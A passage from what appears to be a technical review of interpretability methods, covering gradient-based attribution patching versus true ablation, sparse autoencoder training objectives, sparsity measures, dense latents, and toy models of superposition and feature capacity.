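Kramár and colleagues correct for both problems. They recompute attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the inputs to attention takes less compute in total than two forward passes. To reduce cancellation, they repeat the backward pass, each time setting a different layer's contribution to the gradient to zero, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. They use the scores only to decide which components to ablate first. After ablating the highest-scoring ones, they patch random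 subsets of the remaining components to put a statistical bound on any large effect they missed.

### Comparisons with true ablation

Marks and colleagues found that gradient scores for latents in the small language model Pythia-70M were accurate except in the earliest layers, where the scores were too low. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a broader test with less reassuring results. It mainly compares scores for attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model has to continue a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to".

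| Model and task | Gradient | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |

The second-order method adds the term ½ δᵀHδ, which takes only one more backward pass because it doesn't require the whole matrix H. The five-step version repeats the calculation at five points along the path. According to Zhang and Wang, integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models of 8 billion parameters or more. Their second-order correction clearly improved results on the name task in GPT-2 and Llama, but the single-step version made them worse in Pythia-410M, where the change δ is too large for a second-order approximation.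 No method did well on factual recall.

These errors can change which parts of a model a researcher thinks matter. A head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but gradient attribution underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a change, rather than to the activation function's curvature where the change is made. Correcting only for each neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750 percent. According to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), a few components account for most of the error, and each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task. A few exact ablations can therefore correct the estimates for other components and prompts.

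Individual latents are easier to score than attention heads. Across about 2,500 latents in each of two GPT-2 layers, Zhang and Wang found correlations of at least 0.9996 between gradient scores and true patching effects. This is plausible because one latent is usually a small part of the activation vector, and the leading error grows with the square of the change. Guo and colleagues tested single-latent ablations in four language models and found that, among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91 to 97 percent of cases. A linear regression of the output on the latent's activation was correct in 17 to 35 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the regression, which used only the last token of each prompt. It often predicted no effect for latents that fired earlier, and each such prediction counted as wrong.

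The same researchers also added multiples of latent directions to the activations. The gradient score was nearly exact for small additions. When they added five times a latent's largest observed activation, the true effect per unit differed from the score by more than half in most cases.

A score is also specific to the intervention it approximates. In a model of the fly visual system, *FlyHack* (2026) found that gradient scores for setting a connection to zero had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true effects of doing so, but only 0.19 with the effects of substituting held-out values. The scores were about equally good at identifying the most important connections in both cases, so a mismatch affects the estimated sizes of the effects more than which connections rank highest.

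TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k latents with the highest scores on each input and set the rest to zero, introduce a further error. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) removed one latent at a time and found that the selection of latents in the next layer's autoencoder changed in 74 to 89 percent of cases. A gradient calculation that assumes a fixed selection misses these changes. In one pair of autoencoders, its median error in predicting the new latent values was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Choosing the top k again after applying the gradient's predictions reduced the error to 0.121.

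But when Li used both sets of predicted latents to estimate the effect on the model's choice of verb form, the more accurate set gave worse estimates. Latents that enter or leave the selection change the reconstructed activation by more than the model's own activation changes, so at least some of the switching comes from the autoencoder rather than the model.

### Dictionaries trained for functional effect

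If variance is a poor guide to causal effect, an autoencoder that minimises squared error may use its latents for the wrong features. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead trained the autoencoder to preserve GPT-2's predictions. They inserted the autoencoder's output into GPT-2, ran the remaining layers, and minimised the KL divergence (zero when two probability distributions are identical) between the new predictions and the original ones. They kept the usual sparsity penalty and left GPT-2 unchanged.

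When each autoencoder raised GPT-2's loss by about 0.145, the standard one needed an average of 69.4 active latents per token and the end-to-end one needed 27.5. The end-to-end autoencoder took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. It also reproduced the activations of later layers much less well, so it may reach similar predictions through a different computation. Braun and colleagues trained a third version that also penalised errors in later layers. It used 36.8 latents per token, raised the loss by 0.125, and stayed much closer to the original computation.

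A later result weakens this evidence that squared error selects the wrong features. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained on squared error as usual and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20 to 50 percent of the extra loss that the autoencoder caused. At most sparsity levels it matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time, though it did worse with only 20 active latents. A rank-2 linear adjustment to a finished autoencoder achieved more than half of the same gain. Much of the advantage of end-to-end training therefore seems to come from fixing a simple error that many latents share, rather than from finding different features.

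*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adjusts the language model to suit a fixed autoencoder. This also reduces the loss, but the researcher is then no longer studying the original model. A lower loss doesn't guarantee more useful latents, either. Karvonen's fine-tuning made ReLU autoencoders better at matching single latents to known concepts but worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier.

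Olmo and colleagues kept the squared error and changed which latents may be active. Their gradient-aware autoencoder selects the k latents with the largest values of

z_i (1 + β |w_i · ∇L|)

where z_i is the latent's ordinary score, L is the language model's loss, and β determines how much the gradient counts. Reconstruction was about as good as with ordinary TopK selection, and the model's loss rose slightly less. At 32 active latents, 34 percent of latents were dead, meaning they had stopped firing, against 43 percent for TopK. Adding a latent's direction to the activations also raised the probability of its associated words over five times as much on average.

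Measuring effects more exactly doesn't necessarily improve training. *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses gradient scores to choose which layer of a model its autoencoder should work on for each token. Replacing those scores with true ablation effects gave worse results on measures of the model's behaviour.

Delisle and Tan correct for massive activations without using gradients. They subtract the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this reduced the damage from inserting the autoencoder by up to 44 percent, which suggests that some of the problem with squared error comes from one oversized direction.

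### Redundant and co-active features

Even a perfectly measured ablation can mislead, because it removes one feature while the others stay. Suppose M = min(x_1 + x_2, 1) and both features equal 1. Removing either one leaves M at 1, so each appears unimportant, but removing both reduces M to 0. Gradient attribution also scores both features zero.

To second order, the effect of removing a set of features is the sum of the single effects plus a term for each pair:

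effect of the set ≈ Σ_i (effect of i alone) + Σ_{i<j} δ_iᵀ H δ_j

Single ablations leave out the pair terms. These terms matter only for features that are active together, so the more often two features co-occur, the more their separate scores can mislead. Measuring every pair is rarely practical, since 4,096 latents form 8.4 million pairs.

Ablating a single latent can also exaggerate its importance. Suppose an autoencoder represents the activation (2, 0) as the sum of two latents that contribute (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their second coordinates cancel. Removing the first latent leaves (1, −1), which halves the first coordinate and changes the second from 0 to −1. Any resulting damage counts towards the importance of the removed latent.

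Delisle and Tan found this pattern around the dominant direction in models with massive activations. Each training run split that direction among a different group of latents, whose other components could cancel out. These groups made up about 1 percent of all latents but accounted for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of the total ablation damage. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents, depending on the model, had no match in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents. They then removed only the part of each top latent that lay outside the dominant direction. In four models, this did 88 to 100 percent as much damage as removing the whole latent, which fits the idea that these parts normally cancel each other out.

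Group ablation removes a set of features together and runs the model once. In the two examples above it gives the right answer for the pair: M falls by 1 in the first, and no stray −1 appears in the second. Marks and colleagues used it to check the sets of latents that their gradient scores had selected. They replaced everything outside a set C with its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (M(C) − M(∅)) / (M(full) − M(∅))

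where M(full) is the result for the intact model and M(∅) the result with everything averaged. A score of 1 means that the set accounts for the whole behaviour. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. (The first figure is flattering, because the components included whole reconstruction errors as well as latents.) The reverse test, removing the set and keeping everything else, shows whether the model has a backup. Removing a few of the selected components was enough to eliminate performance, compared with hundreds of neurons.

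Removing more latents usually does more damage, whichever latents they are, so group ablation needs a control. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compares each chosen set with other latents of similar frequency and strength. Removing the chosen sets lowered accuracy by more than expected from the matched sets in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder.

The redundancy a researcher finds also depends on the dictionary. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), removing the top 50 latents of a standard autoencoder lowered a classifier's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. With an autoencoder trained to keep latents steady from one video frame to the next, removing only 10 lowered it by 9.3 points. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that suppressing one latent barely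 changes a classifier's prediction. That latent may be unimportant, or it may have close substitutes.

Removing a larger group of features may not have a larger effect. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) tested a monitor that predicts whether an AI agent needs to use a tool. Removing the monitor's top 5, 10 and 20 latents changed the predicted probability by an average of 0.236, 0.431 and 0.384, respectively. The test had only ten cases, so the smaller effect at 20 latents than at 10 could be due to chance.

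Group ablation also does not determine how to divide an effect among the members of a group. In the first example, ablating both features has an effect of 1, and ablating either one alone has an effect of 0. Giving each feature half is a reasonable convention, but no ablation can show that this is correct.

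## Measuring how sparse features are, and how many are in use

Researchers measure sparsity by running the model on a sample of text and counting how often each feature is active. This does not require ablations. It is harder to decide what counts as active and to collect enough text to see rare features. In trained networks, researchers usually treat the latents of a sparse autoencoder as the features, so the results also depend on the autoencoder.

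### Four measures of sparsity

A feature's activation probability p is the share of inputs on which it is nonzero, so it does not depend on the size of the feature's values. By this measure, a feature that equals 0.01 on every input is as dense as one that equals 10 on every input.

L0 is the number of features that are nonzero on one input. Its average over inputs is the sum of the features' activation probabilities, so 20 features that are each active on a tenth of inputs have an average L0 of 2. As Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues pointed out in 2025, this average doesn't show how activity is spread across features. An autoencoder with 1,000 latents has an average L0 of 10 whether every latent is active on 1 percent of tokens or ten latents are always active and the other 990 never are.

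L1 is the sum of the absolute values of all the features on one input. Many autoencoders use an L1 penalty because L0, the number of nonzero features, has no useful gradient. A small change to a nonzero value leaves L0 unchanged. But L1 depends on how strongly features are active as well as how many are active. Doubling every value doubles L1, even though the same features are active.

Kurtosis measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, extreme values. For a feature with mean zero, it is the average of x⁴ divided by the square of the average of x². A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Suppose that a feature takes the values −a and a with probability p/2 each and is otherwise 0. The average of x² is then pa² and the average of x⁴ is pa⁴, so

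kurtosis = pa⁴ / (pa²)² = 1/p

The size a cancels, and rarer features have higher kurtosis. A feature of this kind has a kurtosis above 3 exactly when p is below 1/3. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, found that 3 is also the value above which features can share dimensions in their toy model.

A high kurtosis doesn't guarantee that a feature is often absent. A feature with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, has a kurtosis of 6 but is almost never exactly zero. Kurtosis can also mislead for on-off features, because their mean is not zero. If such a feature is present on a fraction p of inputs, its kurtosis after subtracting the mean is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which is 8.1 whether the feature is present on 10 percent of inputs or 90 percent.

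The table compares the measures on four inputs, each with four latent values. Kurtosis here is across the four values, without subtracting their mean.

| Latent values | L0 | Values above 0.1 | L1 | Kurtosis | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.74 |

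The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. It is 0 when all values are equal and approaches 1 when one value out of many accounts for the total. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tested 15 measures against six criteria. For example, multiplying every value by the same number should leave sparsity unchanged, and adding zeros should increase it. Only the Gini index met all six. However, it doesn't give the number of active features, which is needed to estimate interference.

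### Counting on a trained model

All of these measures except the Gini index take little compute. For each latent, a researcher keeps a running count of the tokens on which it was nonzero, and running totals of its value and of that value's second, third and fourth powers. The researcher can then discard the activations. An autoencoder with 131,072 latents needs about 655,000 numbers, five per latent, and each token requires one forward pass through the language model and one through the encoder.

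Researchers usually present the results as a histogram of activation probabilities. Bricken and colleagues, who call these probabilities feature densities, plot them on a logarithmic scale because they vary widely. They used the histograms to compare autoencoders during development, looking at how many features each one had recovered and how rare the rarest were.

Rare features require large samples. In N independent tokens, a feature with activation probability p fires about Np times. The chance of never seeing it is about e^(−Np), and the relative standard error of its estimated frequency is about 1/√(Np). For a feature that fires once in a million tokens:

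- **1 million tokens** give one expected firing and a 37 percent chance of seeing none.
- **10 million tokens** make it almost certain to appear, but the estimated frequency still has a standard error of 32 percent.
- **100 million tokens** reduce the standard error to 10 percent.

These figures are optimistic because tokens from the same document are not independent. If a feature fires 50 times in every document that mentions an obscure topic, 100 firings come from only two documents, and the error is closer to 70 percent. Sampling a few tokens from each of many documents reduces this problem. Bricken and colleagues built their training set by sampling 250 tokens from each of 40 million contexts.

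A "dead" latent may just be very rare. If a latent never fires in N independent tokens, we can be 95 percent confident only that its activation probability is below about 3/N. During training, Bricken and colleagues reset latents that had not fired in 12,500 steps of 8,192 activation vectors each, or about 102 million vectors. A latent that fires on average once in 100 million vectors would have more than a one-in-three chance of being reset.

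### What counts as active

Activation probability and L0 both depend on the threshold above which a feature counts as active. Suppose a feature has a value of about 5 on 0.1 percent of tokens, and on all other tokens its measured value is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Counting every positive value gives an activation probability of 50 percent. A threshold of 0.3 gives 0.235 percent, which is more than twice the true figure, and a threshold of 0.5 gives 0.1 percent. Hurley and Rickard consider L0 completely inappropriate for noisy data, and they dislike the thresholded version because it depends so much on the choice of threshold.

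Many language models use smooth activation functions, and their neurons almost never output exactly zero. Without a threshold, the L0 of a layer (its count of nonzero activations) is just its number of neurons. Sparse autoencoders do produce exact zeros, but their weak activations are often unreliable. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens. Of the tokens on which the latent is active, 81 percent are in Arabic script. The share is 25 percent where the latent is barely active and 98 percent where its value is above 5.

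A higher threshold would remove most of these false positives, but it would not recover the cases the latent misses. In a random sample, the latent did not fire on the Arabic prefix meaning "the", but a different latent did. How often a latent fires is therefore only a rough estimate of how often the concept in its label appears.

The autoencoder's activation function affects the count too. In a TopK autoencoder, which allows only k active latents, a latent's frequency also depends on how strongly the others activate. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes latents in GPT-2 small that track a token's position in the text and would probably be active more often without this limit.

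### The spread of frequencies in language models

Latent frequencies in language models span many orders of magnitude. In one of Bricken and colleagues' autoencoders, the histogram of these frequencies has a peak near one token in 10 million and another near one in 100,000. The second peak may be two peaks, one near one in 100,000 and one near one in 1,000. Bricken and colleagues could interpret almost all the latents they examined in the more frequent group, but almost none in the rarer group.

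They concluded that the rarer group, which they call the ultralow density cluster, is probably an artefact of training the autoencoder. With longer training, more of these latents stopped activating altogether. In many small experiments, frequency alone cleanly separated the two groups. In larger ones the groups overlapped in frequency, but each latent's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors still distinguished them.

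Some very rare latents may still represent real features. Bricken and colleagues kept finding rarer features as they increased the number of latents, which suggests that they had not found all the features even in a one-layer model. The lower end of a frequency histogram therefore reflects the limits of the autoencoder and its training data as much as the rarest features in the network.

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that latent frequencies tend towards a Zipf distribution, like the frequencies of English words, which are roughly proportional to 1/(r + 2.7), where r is the word's rank. If 10,000 latents followed the same curve, the most common would fire about 2,700 times as often as the rarest. The paper tested the idea by fixing how many tokens each latent could be active on. Autoencoders with Zipf-distributed limits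 recovered over 10 percent more of the language model's loss than those with equal limits. This is good evidence that features are not equally common, but weaker evidence for a Zipf distribution, since another unequal distribution might do as well. The usual toy model gives every feature the same p, so it leaves out a large source of variation between features.

### Are dense latents real?

Dense latents, at the other end of the histogram, are usually defined as those active on more than 10 percent of tokens. They fit poorly with a method that assumes sparse features, and many are hard to interpret. In GPT-2 small, the two densest latents in several differently trained autoencoders were active on about 40 and 35 percent of tokens. One activated more strongly later in the text and the other more strongly earlier. A third, active on about 30 percent, responded most strongly to the first token,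 and a fourth, active on about 20 percent, was somehow related to repetition.

If dense latents are artefacts, it makes sense to train autoencoders without them. Smith and colleagues did this by adding a term to the L0 penalty that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. In simplified form, the penalty is

Σ_i (f_i + f_i²/f_0)

where f_i is the frequency of latent i and f_0 determines where the squared term takes over. This largely eliminated dense latents in Gemma 2 9B, at a modest cost in reconstruction.

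Smith and colleagues were not sure that this was an improvement. Dense latents might be meaningful, and the penalty might break each one into several rarer latents that are just as hard to interpret. Splitting a dense latent this way can lower the penalty without changing the average L0. With f_0 = 0.1, the penalty is 3.0 for one latent active on 50 percent of tokens, but only 0.55 in total for 50 latents active on 1 percent each, although both contribute 0.5 to the average L0.

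Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that dense latents reflect something in the model, in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They took an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents, but it should have learned some if autoencoders produced them regardless of the data. Dense latents still appeared when the subspace of an equally large set of non-dense latents was removed instead, and training for longer did not reduce their number.

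Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent with a ReLU cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that takes both signs. A feature that is always active can therefore appear as two latents that are each active about half the time, and neither latent's frequency matches the feature's activation probability.

Sun and colleagues also identified what some of the dense latents do. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, which is relevant to almost every prediction. Others promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. At layer 25, 21 of the dense latents did this, or about a fifth, which implies that the layer has roughly 100 dense latents. Together they add at least 10 to the average L0. Another group barely affects which token the model predicts but changes its confidence.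 Ablating one pair reduced the entropy of the output, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers froze the scaling in the model's normalisation step.

A stranger group of latents seems to mark whichever topic is under discussion. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each latent and asked another language model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs where steering worked best, the second model's answer was uncertain in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. If this interpretation is right, no fixed description of these latents would be accurate, even though they have a clear function.

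Other work from 2025 partly supports these findings. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find the same dense subspace but divide it into different latents. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest features in a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates a language model's MLP layers rather than reconstructing its activations. Many of them concern punctuation or grammar. With 30 million features, the transcoder had plenty of room to split the dense ones into rarer ones. Unlike the autoencoder latents, the dense features did not form opposite pairs.

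The dense subspace is probably real, but individual dense latents are more doubtful. Dense features are active on many of the same tokens, so sparsity does little to distinguish them from mixtures. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and suspect that some are noisy sums of sparse features. Arguments that rely on small p don't apply to the features that are genuinely dense.

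### An effective number of features

The number of latents in an autoencoder is a poor estimate of how many features a layer uses, because the experimenter chooses it. Counting the latents that ever fire is not much better, since it gives a latent that fires once the same weight as one that fires constantly. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, weight latents by how much they are used. Each latent's share s_i is its total activation over a sample divided by the total activation of all latents. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

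F = exp(−Σ_i s_i ln s_i)

If four latents have equal shares, F is 4, and if one latent accounts for all the activation, F is 1. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94 and F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the layer's width gives the paper's measure of superposition, which in this last example is about 1.3 if the layer has two neurons. A value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons.

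F needs no activation threshold, because weak noise adds little to a latent's share. However, the share depends on both how often a latent is active and how strongly, so a latent with the value 1 on 10 percent of tokens has the same share as one with the value 10 on 1 percent.

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, citing Shannon's source coding theorem. This seems too strong, because the theorem concerns the average number of bits needed to transmit a symbol, not the number of dimensions a set of features needs. Four independent features with the shares above still need four dimensions for a linear readout to recover them all exactly. It seems better to treat F as an index of how widely activity is spread, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using it for comparisons, not as a literal count.

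They validated the measure on 100 toy autoencoders of the kind described earlier, with 20 features, five dimensions and a wide range of sparsities. For each toy model, they calculated the amount of superposition from the weights, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 40 latents on the activations and estimated the same quantity from the latents alone. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94. An alternative based on the size of the weights worked well on the toy models but failed on the sparse autoencoders, giving values of 0.1 to 0.7 where 1 to 4 was expected. The result shows that F, estimated from a sparse autoencoder's latents, can rank toy models by superposition, but a high correlation does not establish that the absolute values are right.

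Bereska and colleagues then applied the measure to several small networks:

- **Dropout.** This training method randomly switches off neurons. It reduced F by up to 50 percent in networks trained on parity problems, with the largest reductions in narrow networks. Their explanation is that each feature has to be spread over several neurons to survive, which leaves room for fewer features. Dropout would then make neurons more polysemantic while reducing superposition.
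- **Grokking.** Some networks memorise their training data and only much later, quite suddenly, learn the general rule. In a network trained to add numbers modulo 53, F dropped sharply when this happened. Over training, F had a correlation of 0.91 with the local learning coefficient, a separate measure of model complexity.
- **Sorting and reversing sequences.** F settled at about 10 features for sorting and 12 for reversal. As the researchers compressed the networks, F divided by width rose to 1 and no further, and more compression ruined performance. The likely reason is that these tasks use most of their features on every input, so there is too little sparsity for superposition to work.

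The results are what one would expect from the toy model, but Bereska and colleagues call them preliminary, and the explanation of the dropout result is untested.

In the language model Pythia-70M, F levelled off after about 20,000 samples. A sample that small has only a 2 percent chance of containing a feature that fires once in a million tokens, so F needs few samples largely because rare features hardly affect it. This is a disadvantage for counting the distinct features a layer stores. For one MLP layer in which 21,000 latents were active, Bereska and colleagues give F as 5,600 in one place and 10,000 in another, both well above the layer's width.

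The larger problem is that faults in the autoencoder distort F. Suppose the latent with a share of 0.7 in the earlier example splits into two latents that always fire together, each with a share of 0.35. The reconstruction can stay the same, but F rises from 2.6 to 4.2. In tests on parity problems, F levelled off as the researchers added latents if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if it was weak. A very strong penalty suppressed real features. Similarly, a badly chosen target L0 can make latents mix correlated features. Comparing F between networks is therefore meaningful only if the autoencoders have the same settings, and even then one network's features may be easier to split than another's.

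Shi and colleagues propose a stricter count called the packing degree. It is the largest number of overlapping features that a single decoder of a given type can recover within a given error, divided by the layer's width. For two rare on-off features stored as an antipodal pair in one dimension, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU decoder and 0 with a linear one if the permitted error is small. The definition makes clear what it means for a feature to be usable, but calculating the packing degree requires the true feature values, which researchers have only for toy models.

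## How importance and sparsity decide which features share a dimension

Suppose two features compete for a layer with only one dimension. They are independent, and each equals 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest. The first has importance 1 and the second has importance I, which is at most 1. The decoder is the one from the toy autoencoder, with a ReLU but no biases.

If the layer stores only the first feature, it makes an error whenever the second is active, so the average loss is Ip. If it stores both as an antipodal pair, it makes errors only when both are active. Their contributions then cancel, both outputs are 0, and the average loss is (1 + I)p². Sharing the dimension is better when

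(1 + I)p² < Ip, or p < I/(1 + I)

This threshold is 0.5 if the features are equally important, and about 0.09 if the second is a tenth as important as the first. A less important feature must be sparser to share the dimension, because each collision also causes an error on the more important one. The p² term applies only when the features are independent, so correlated features have a different threshold.

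### Grouping the loss by number of active features

With n features, Elhage and colleagues split the toy model's loss according to how many features are active:

L = (1 − p)^n L_0 + p(1 − p)^(n−1) L_1 + p²(1 − p)^(n−2) L_2 + … + p^n L_n

L_k is the loss summed over every choice of k active features. L_0 only penalises positive biases, which produce false outputs when no feature is active. As p falls, L_1 accounts for most of the loss from storing or dropping a feature. With 20 features, 91 percent of the inputs that contain any active feature contain exactly one when p = 0.01, and 99 percent do when p = 0.001.

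If feature i is the only one active, the loss is

I_i (x_i − ReLU(‖w_i‖² x_i + b_i))² + Σ_{j≠i} I_j ReLU((w_i · w_j) x_i + b_j)²

The first term shrinks as the model represents feature i better. The second term adds up the false outputs for absent features. If the biases are zero or negative, features whose directions are 90° or more from w_i add nothing to this sum, so negative interference doesn't increase the loss when only one feature is active. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference, as in the pentagon.

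Negative interference starts to cause error when two overlapping features are active together, because it then reduces the output of a feature that is present. If the features in an antipodal pair have values 1 and 0.4, the outputs are 0.6 and 0. How often this happens to a feature depends on how many others it overlaps with, not on the size of the whole model. In a layer with 400 features and p = 0.01, an average of four features are active per input, but a feature in an antipodal pair overlaps only with its partner, which is active 1 percent of the time.

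### Phase diagrams

Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and one dimension. They kept the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied p from 1 to 0.01. For each combination of importance and p, they trained ten models, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The resulting phase diagram has three regions, in which the second feature is ignored, shares the dimension, or has it to itself.

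The on-off example has regions with the same layout. Storing only the first feature leaves a loss of Ip, storing only the second leaves p, and storing both leaves (1 + I)p². At p = 0.2, storing both gives the lowest loss when the second feature is between 0.25 and 4 times as important as the first. At p = 0.01, the range is from about 0.01 to 99. At p = 0.5, it shrinks to the single point I = 1.

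The boundaries are abrupt because the best arrangement changes where two loss curves cross. The lowest achievable loss is continuous there but changes slope abruptly, and the weight on the second feature jumps between 0 and −1. Physicists call this a first-order phase change. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this behavior by calculating the losses of these three arrangements for their own feature distribution, and found a similar pattern with three features in two dimensions.

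The three-feature calculation covers dropping a feature and putting two of them in an antipodal pair, but not spreading all three evenly around a circle. For equally important on-off features without biases, the loss is p for dropping one, 2p² for a pair plus a dedicated dimension, and 1.5p²(1 + p) for the triangle. At p = 0.1, these are 0.1, 0.02 and 0.0165, so the triangle is best. As Shi and colleagues point out, the triangle recovers any single active feature exactly, whatever its strength. It fails completely when all three are equally active, because their directions sum to zero, as if no feature were active.

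Comparing a few fixed arrangements also makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. In the two-feature example with p = 0.1 and I = 0.1, just above the threshold for sharing, storing the first feature alone gives a loss of 0.0100 and a full antipodal pair gives 0.0110. Storing the second feature at two-thirds of full length gives only 0.0082. In a comment published alongside the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature model exactly, without biases, and found that part of the transition is continuous. This explains why the trained phase diagram is blurry where the three regions meet.

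McGrath found a fourth arrangement, which he called the "confused feature" regime. When both features are important and often active, the model stores them along nearly the same direction, each with a length of about 0.71. In the on-off example, each output is then half the sum of the two features, and the loss is (1 + I)p(1 − p)/2. This is lower than the loss of an antipodal pair when p is above 1/3. The advantage depends partly on the model having no biases. If biases can supply average values, this arrangement is no better than storing one feature when the features are equally important, and the antipodal pair is best up to p = 0.5.

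Too little training can also blur the diagram. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 dimensions and between 20 and 160 equally important features. With 20 features, each could have its own dimension, but about 8 percent appeared to be in superposition at 95 percent sparsity, and 82 percent at 99 percent sparsity, because the models had not trained for long enough. A rare feature appears in few training batches, so its direction takes longer to settle. Very sparse toy models therefore need more training steps before their overlaps are reliable evidence of superposition.

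If the hidden layer also has a ReLU, individual neurons go through similar changes. Elhage and colleagues trained such models with ten features and five neurons, making each feature three-quarters as important as the one before. Each model they showed had the lowest loss of 1,000 they trained. When features were dense, each neuron represented one feature. As sparsity rose, more neurons represented several features, and some models contained both kinds of neuron.

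### Capacity and its marginal value

Sharing is a matter of degree, and a feature's capacity measures how much of a dimension it gets. Scherlis and colleagues define it as

C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

The sum includes j = i, so a feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and each overlap lowers it. A feature with no direction has a capacity of 0. Each feature in an antipodal pair of unit length has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Elhage and colleagues use an equivalent formula and call the result feature dimensionality.

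The capacities in a layer of width m add up to at most m, so giving one feature more capacity can leave less for the others. If the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, C_i is the squared correlation between feature i and its readout before the bias and ReLU. A ReLU decoder can recover features much more accurately than this linear readout, as it does for a rare antipodal pair, so a capacity of 1/2 doesn't mean that the model loses half the information.

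Scherlis and colleagues treat training as a problem of spending this budget. Suppose we move a small amount of capacity from one feature to another. The loss falls if the second feature's marginal value, meaning the reduction in loss per unit of extra capacity, is higher than the first's. At the optimum, no such move can help, so there is a single cut-off value that sorts the features:

- **Ignored (C_i = 0).** Even the first bit of capacity is worth no more than the cut-off.
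- **Shared (C_i between 0 and 1).** The feature's marginal value equals the cut-off.
- **Dedicated (C_i = 1).** The feature's marginal value is still at or above the cut-off when it has a whole dimension.

Features share dimensions only if capacity has diminishing returns. If each extra bit of capacity lowers the loss more than the last, it is better to give a whole dimension to one of two equal features than to split it between them. This argument holds for any definition of capacity under which extra capacity never raises the loss and each allocation within the budget can be achieved by some set of directions. Scherlis and colleagues proved the second condition for their definition.

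### Solving a quadratic model

To find the marginal values explicitly, Scherlis and colleagues used a simpler model that computes one number instead of reconstructing its input. The target is a weighted sum of squares:

y = v_1 x_1² + v_2 x_2² + … + v_n x_n²

The model has only m neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the features, and it adds up their outputs and a bias. The features are independent with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis k, which is higher for sparser features. The weight v_i plays the role of importance. After choosing the best bias, the expected squared error is

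(k − 1) Σ_i (‖w_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)²

The first sum measures how far the model's weight on each square is from the correct one. The second comes from products such as x_1 x_2, which appear in the model's output but not in the target. Higher kurtosis makes the first sum matter more relative to the second, which favours storing extra features even though this causes some interference.

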